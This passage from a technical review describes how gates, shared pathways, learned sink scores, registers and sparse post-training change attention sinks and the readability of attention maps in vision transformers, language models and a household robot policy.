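Fesser's team tested whether this carries over to ViTs. They distinguished idle sinks, whose value vectors are at most a fifth as long as the average, from broadcasting sinks, whose values are at least half as long and therefore add a shared vector to many tokens. A gate can replace an idle sink, but it offers no other way to share a vector. The team therefore built a second component, a shared pathway that pools all tokens into one vector g and adds it back to each of them:

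$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+h_i+\gamma_i\,W_G\,g$$

The strength γ_i is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each token. The vector g has no position in the sequence, so no token can attend to it. On a small artificial task that required broadcasting, one token still received 91 percent of the attention after the team added the pathway. Adding a training penalty on the part of the attention output that is the same for all tokens lowered this to 6 percent, while the task error stayed about the same (0.144 compared with 0.140).

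They then trained four ViT-Large models. The table gives the number of sinks per image and the scores in percent.

| Model | Idle sinks | Broadcasting sinks | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2 | 21.2 | 60.1 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0 | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9 | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6 | 21.7 | 61.0 |

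The gate removed the idle sinks but increased the number of broadcasting sinks about 40-fold. The model with the fewest broadcasting sinks had the worst scores, so a low sink count does not indicate a good model.

The increase in broadcasting sinks is better established than the removal of idle ones. The team counted a token as a sink if at least 90 percent of the queries gave it half or more of their attention. By that rule, the unmodified model had only 0.45 sinks of any kind per image across 368 heads, so there were very few idle sinks to remove. Under a stricter rule that includes every query, it had at most 0.02 idle sinks per image, while the increase in broadcasting sinks remained. The team also trained only one model of each kind, and the two with the pathway started from different settings.

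Gates and registers seem to complement each other. In the team's separate experiment with three runs per design, this type of gate alone raised the overlap on VOC 2012 from 43.8 to 48.0 percent, registers alone to 49.9 percent, and the two together to 52.2 percent.

A gate can remove a misleading bright spot from an attention map, but it also scales the head's output by a factor that the map does not show. A head might place 90 percent of its attention on a dog's face while its gate values are all 0.01, so almost none of its output reaches the residual stream. The map would look sensible but badly overstate the head's role. For gated models, it is therefore better to plot the gated contributions.

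### Learnable sink scores

A smaller change gives each head an imaginary extra token to attend to. OpenAI's gpt-oss language models do this with one learned number b per head, which takes part in the softmax but has no value vector:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here s_ij is the usual scaled score. The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one, and the learned sink absorbs the rest. If every head used the sink, the first token would no longer dominate the attention map, and an idle head's map would show almost no attention to any real token.

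In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a learned sink of this kind in a language model with 10 billion parameters. It took most of the surplus attention in some heads, but in several others the first token remained the sink. The learned sink also did not consistently improve prediction on agent tasks, and the team left it out of the final design.

This may be because b is the same for every query, while the first token's score depends on the query. A head can therefore use the first token, but not b, to set a high threshold for some queries and a low one for others. The key bias that Gu and colleagues tested also has a score that depends on the query, and in their small models the sink moved to that bias. Training the same model once with each design would test this explanation. Until then, researchers working on a model with learned sinks should still check how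 much attention the first token receives.

### A robot policy with readable maps

The robot policy in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* combined registers with learned sinks. Before this change, the policy's attention maps looked almost the same whatever the robot was doing, and the average maps of different episodes had a correlation of 0.97. Oversized position embeddings in the image encoder caused twelve grid cells to receive 31.9 percent of all attention to the images.

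The team continued training from the earlier model with eight registers per camera, 12 extra tokens elsewhere in the network, and a learned sink in every attention layer. Unlike the sinks in gpt-oss, these had learned value vectors, so a head that attended to one added a constant instead of nothing.

At first the registers hardly changed, and the same cells kept attracting attention. The model already had working sinks, so training probably put little pressure on it to move them. The team then paused training, copied the position embeddings of the most attended cells into the registers, and replaced each of those cells' embeddings with the average of its neighbors'. Prediction error rose but recovered within a few hundred steps, and attention then followed the objects and the robot's grippers.

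This case had no controls. The published "before" map shows the robot turning on a radio, and the "after" map shows it making popcorn. The maps use different color scales, and the model had learned 50 new tasks in between. The team reports that the change made debugging easier but reports no evidence that it made the robot more successful.

The old maps correctly showed which cells the model attended to, but they were uninformative because the attention was nearly constant. The new maps reveal more about where attention goes, but they don't show whether the robot's actions depend on the bag of popcorn it attends to. Hiding the bag from the cameras, or moving it, and measuring the change in the planned movements would test that.

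### Sparse post-training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change attention much more drastically, by training a finished language model to close almost all the connections between its tokens. Each connection gets a switch G_ij, which is either 0 or 1:

$$G_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big),\qquad h_i=W_O\sum_j G_{ij}A_{ij}v_j$$

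The switch is open with probability σ(q_i·k_j), so connections with very negative scores are nearly always closed. Training minimizes the expected number of open connections while keeping the model's prediction error near a chosen target. It raises the penalty on open connections when the error is below the target and lowers it when the error is above.

The switch acts after the softmax, and the model does not rescale the remaining weights, so they can sum to anything from zero to one. A head with nothing to add can switch off every connection. This removes the requirement that the weights sum to one, which, according to most theories, makes sinks useful.

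Sinks largely disappeared in the sparse version. In the ordinary GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, attention to BOS rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, it occurs mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 on (counting from 0). Some of this decline may reflect how few connections are left. On average, only 0.22 percent stay open, or fewer than ten per head for a text of 64 tokens.

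Prediction got only slightly worse. The target error for GPT-2 was 3.50, up from 3.48, or about 2 percent higher perplexity. For OLMo-7B, where 0.44 percent of the connections stayed open, the target was 2.29, up from 2.25. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single GPU.

The sparse models are much easier to analyze. Draye and colleagues gave the ordinary and sparse versions of GPT-2 a string of letters to copy and looked for the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90 percent of each model's preference for the right letter. That set had 61 heads in the ordinary model and 9 in the sparse one. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the influence that features for "large" had on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the ordinary model.

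The sparse model's attention map also reflects that model more faithfully than an ordinary attention map reflects an ordinary model. A closed connection transmits nothing, so a blank space in the map proves that the head moved no information between those two tokens. An open connection is weaker evidence that information moved, because its value vector can still be short.

But the sparse model does not work the same way as the original. When Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by importance on two tasks, only 40 to 50 percent of the top heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. For individual connections within matching heads, the overlap was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for heads paired at random. The team expected this because they wanted a simpler computation rather than a trimmed copy of the old one. So a researcher can't use the sparse version to learn how the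 original GPT-2 copies a letter. This is not a problem if people use the sparse model in place of the original.
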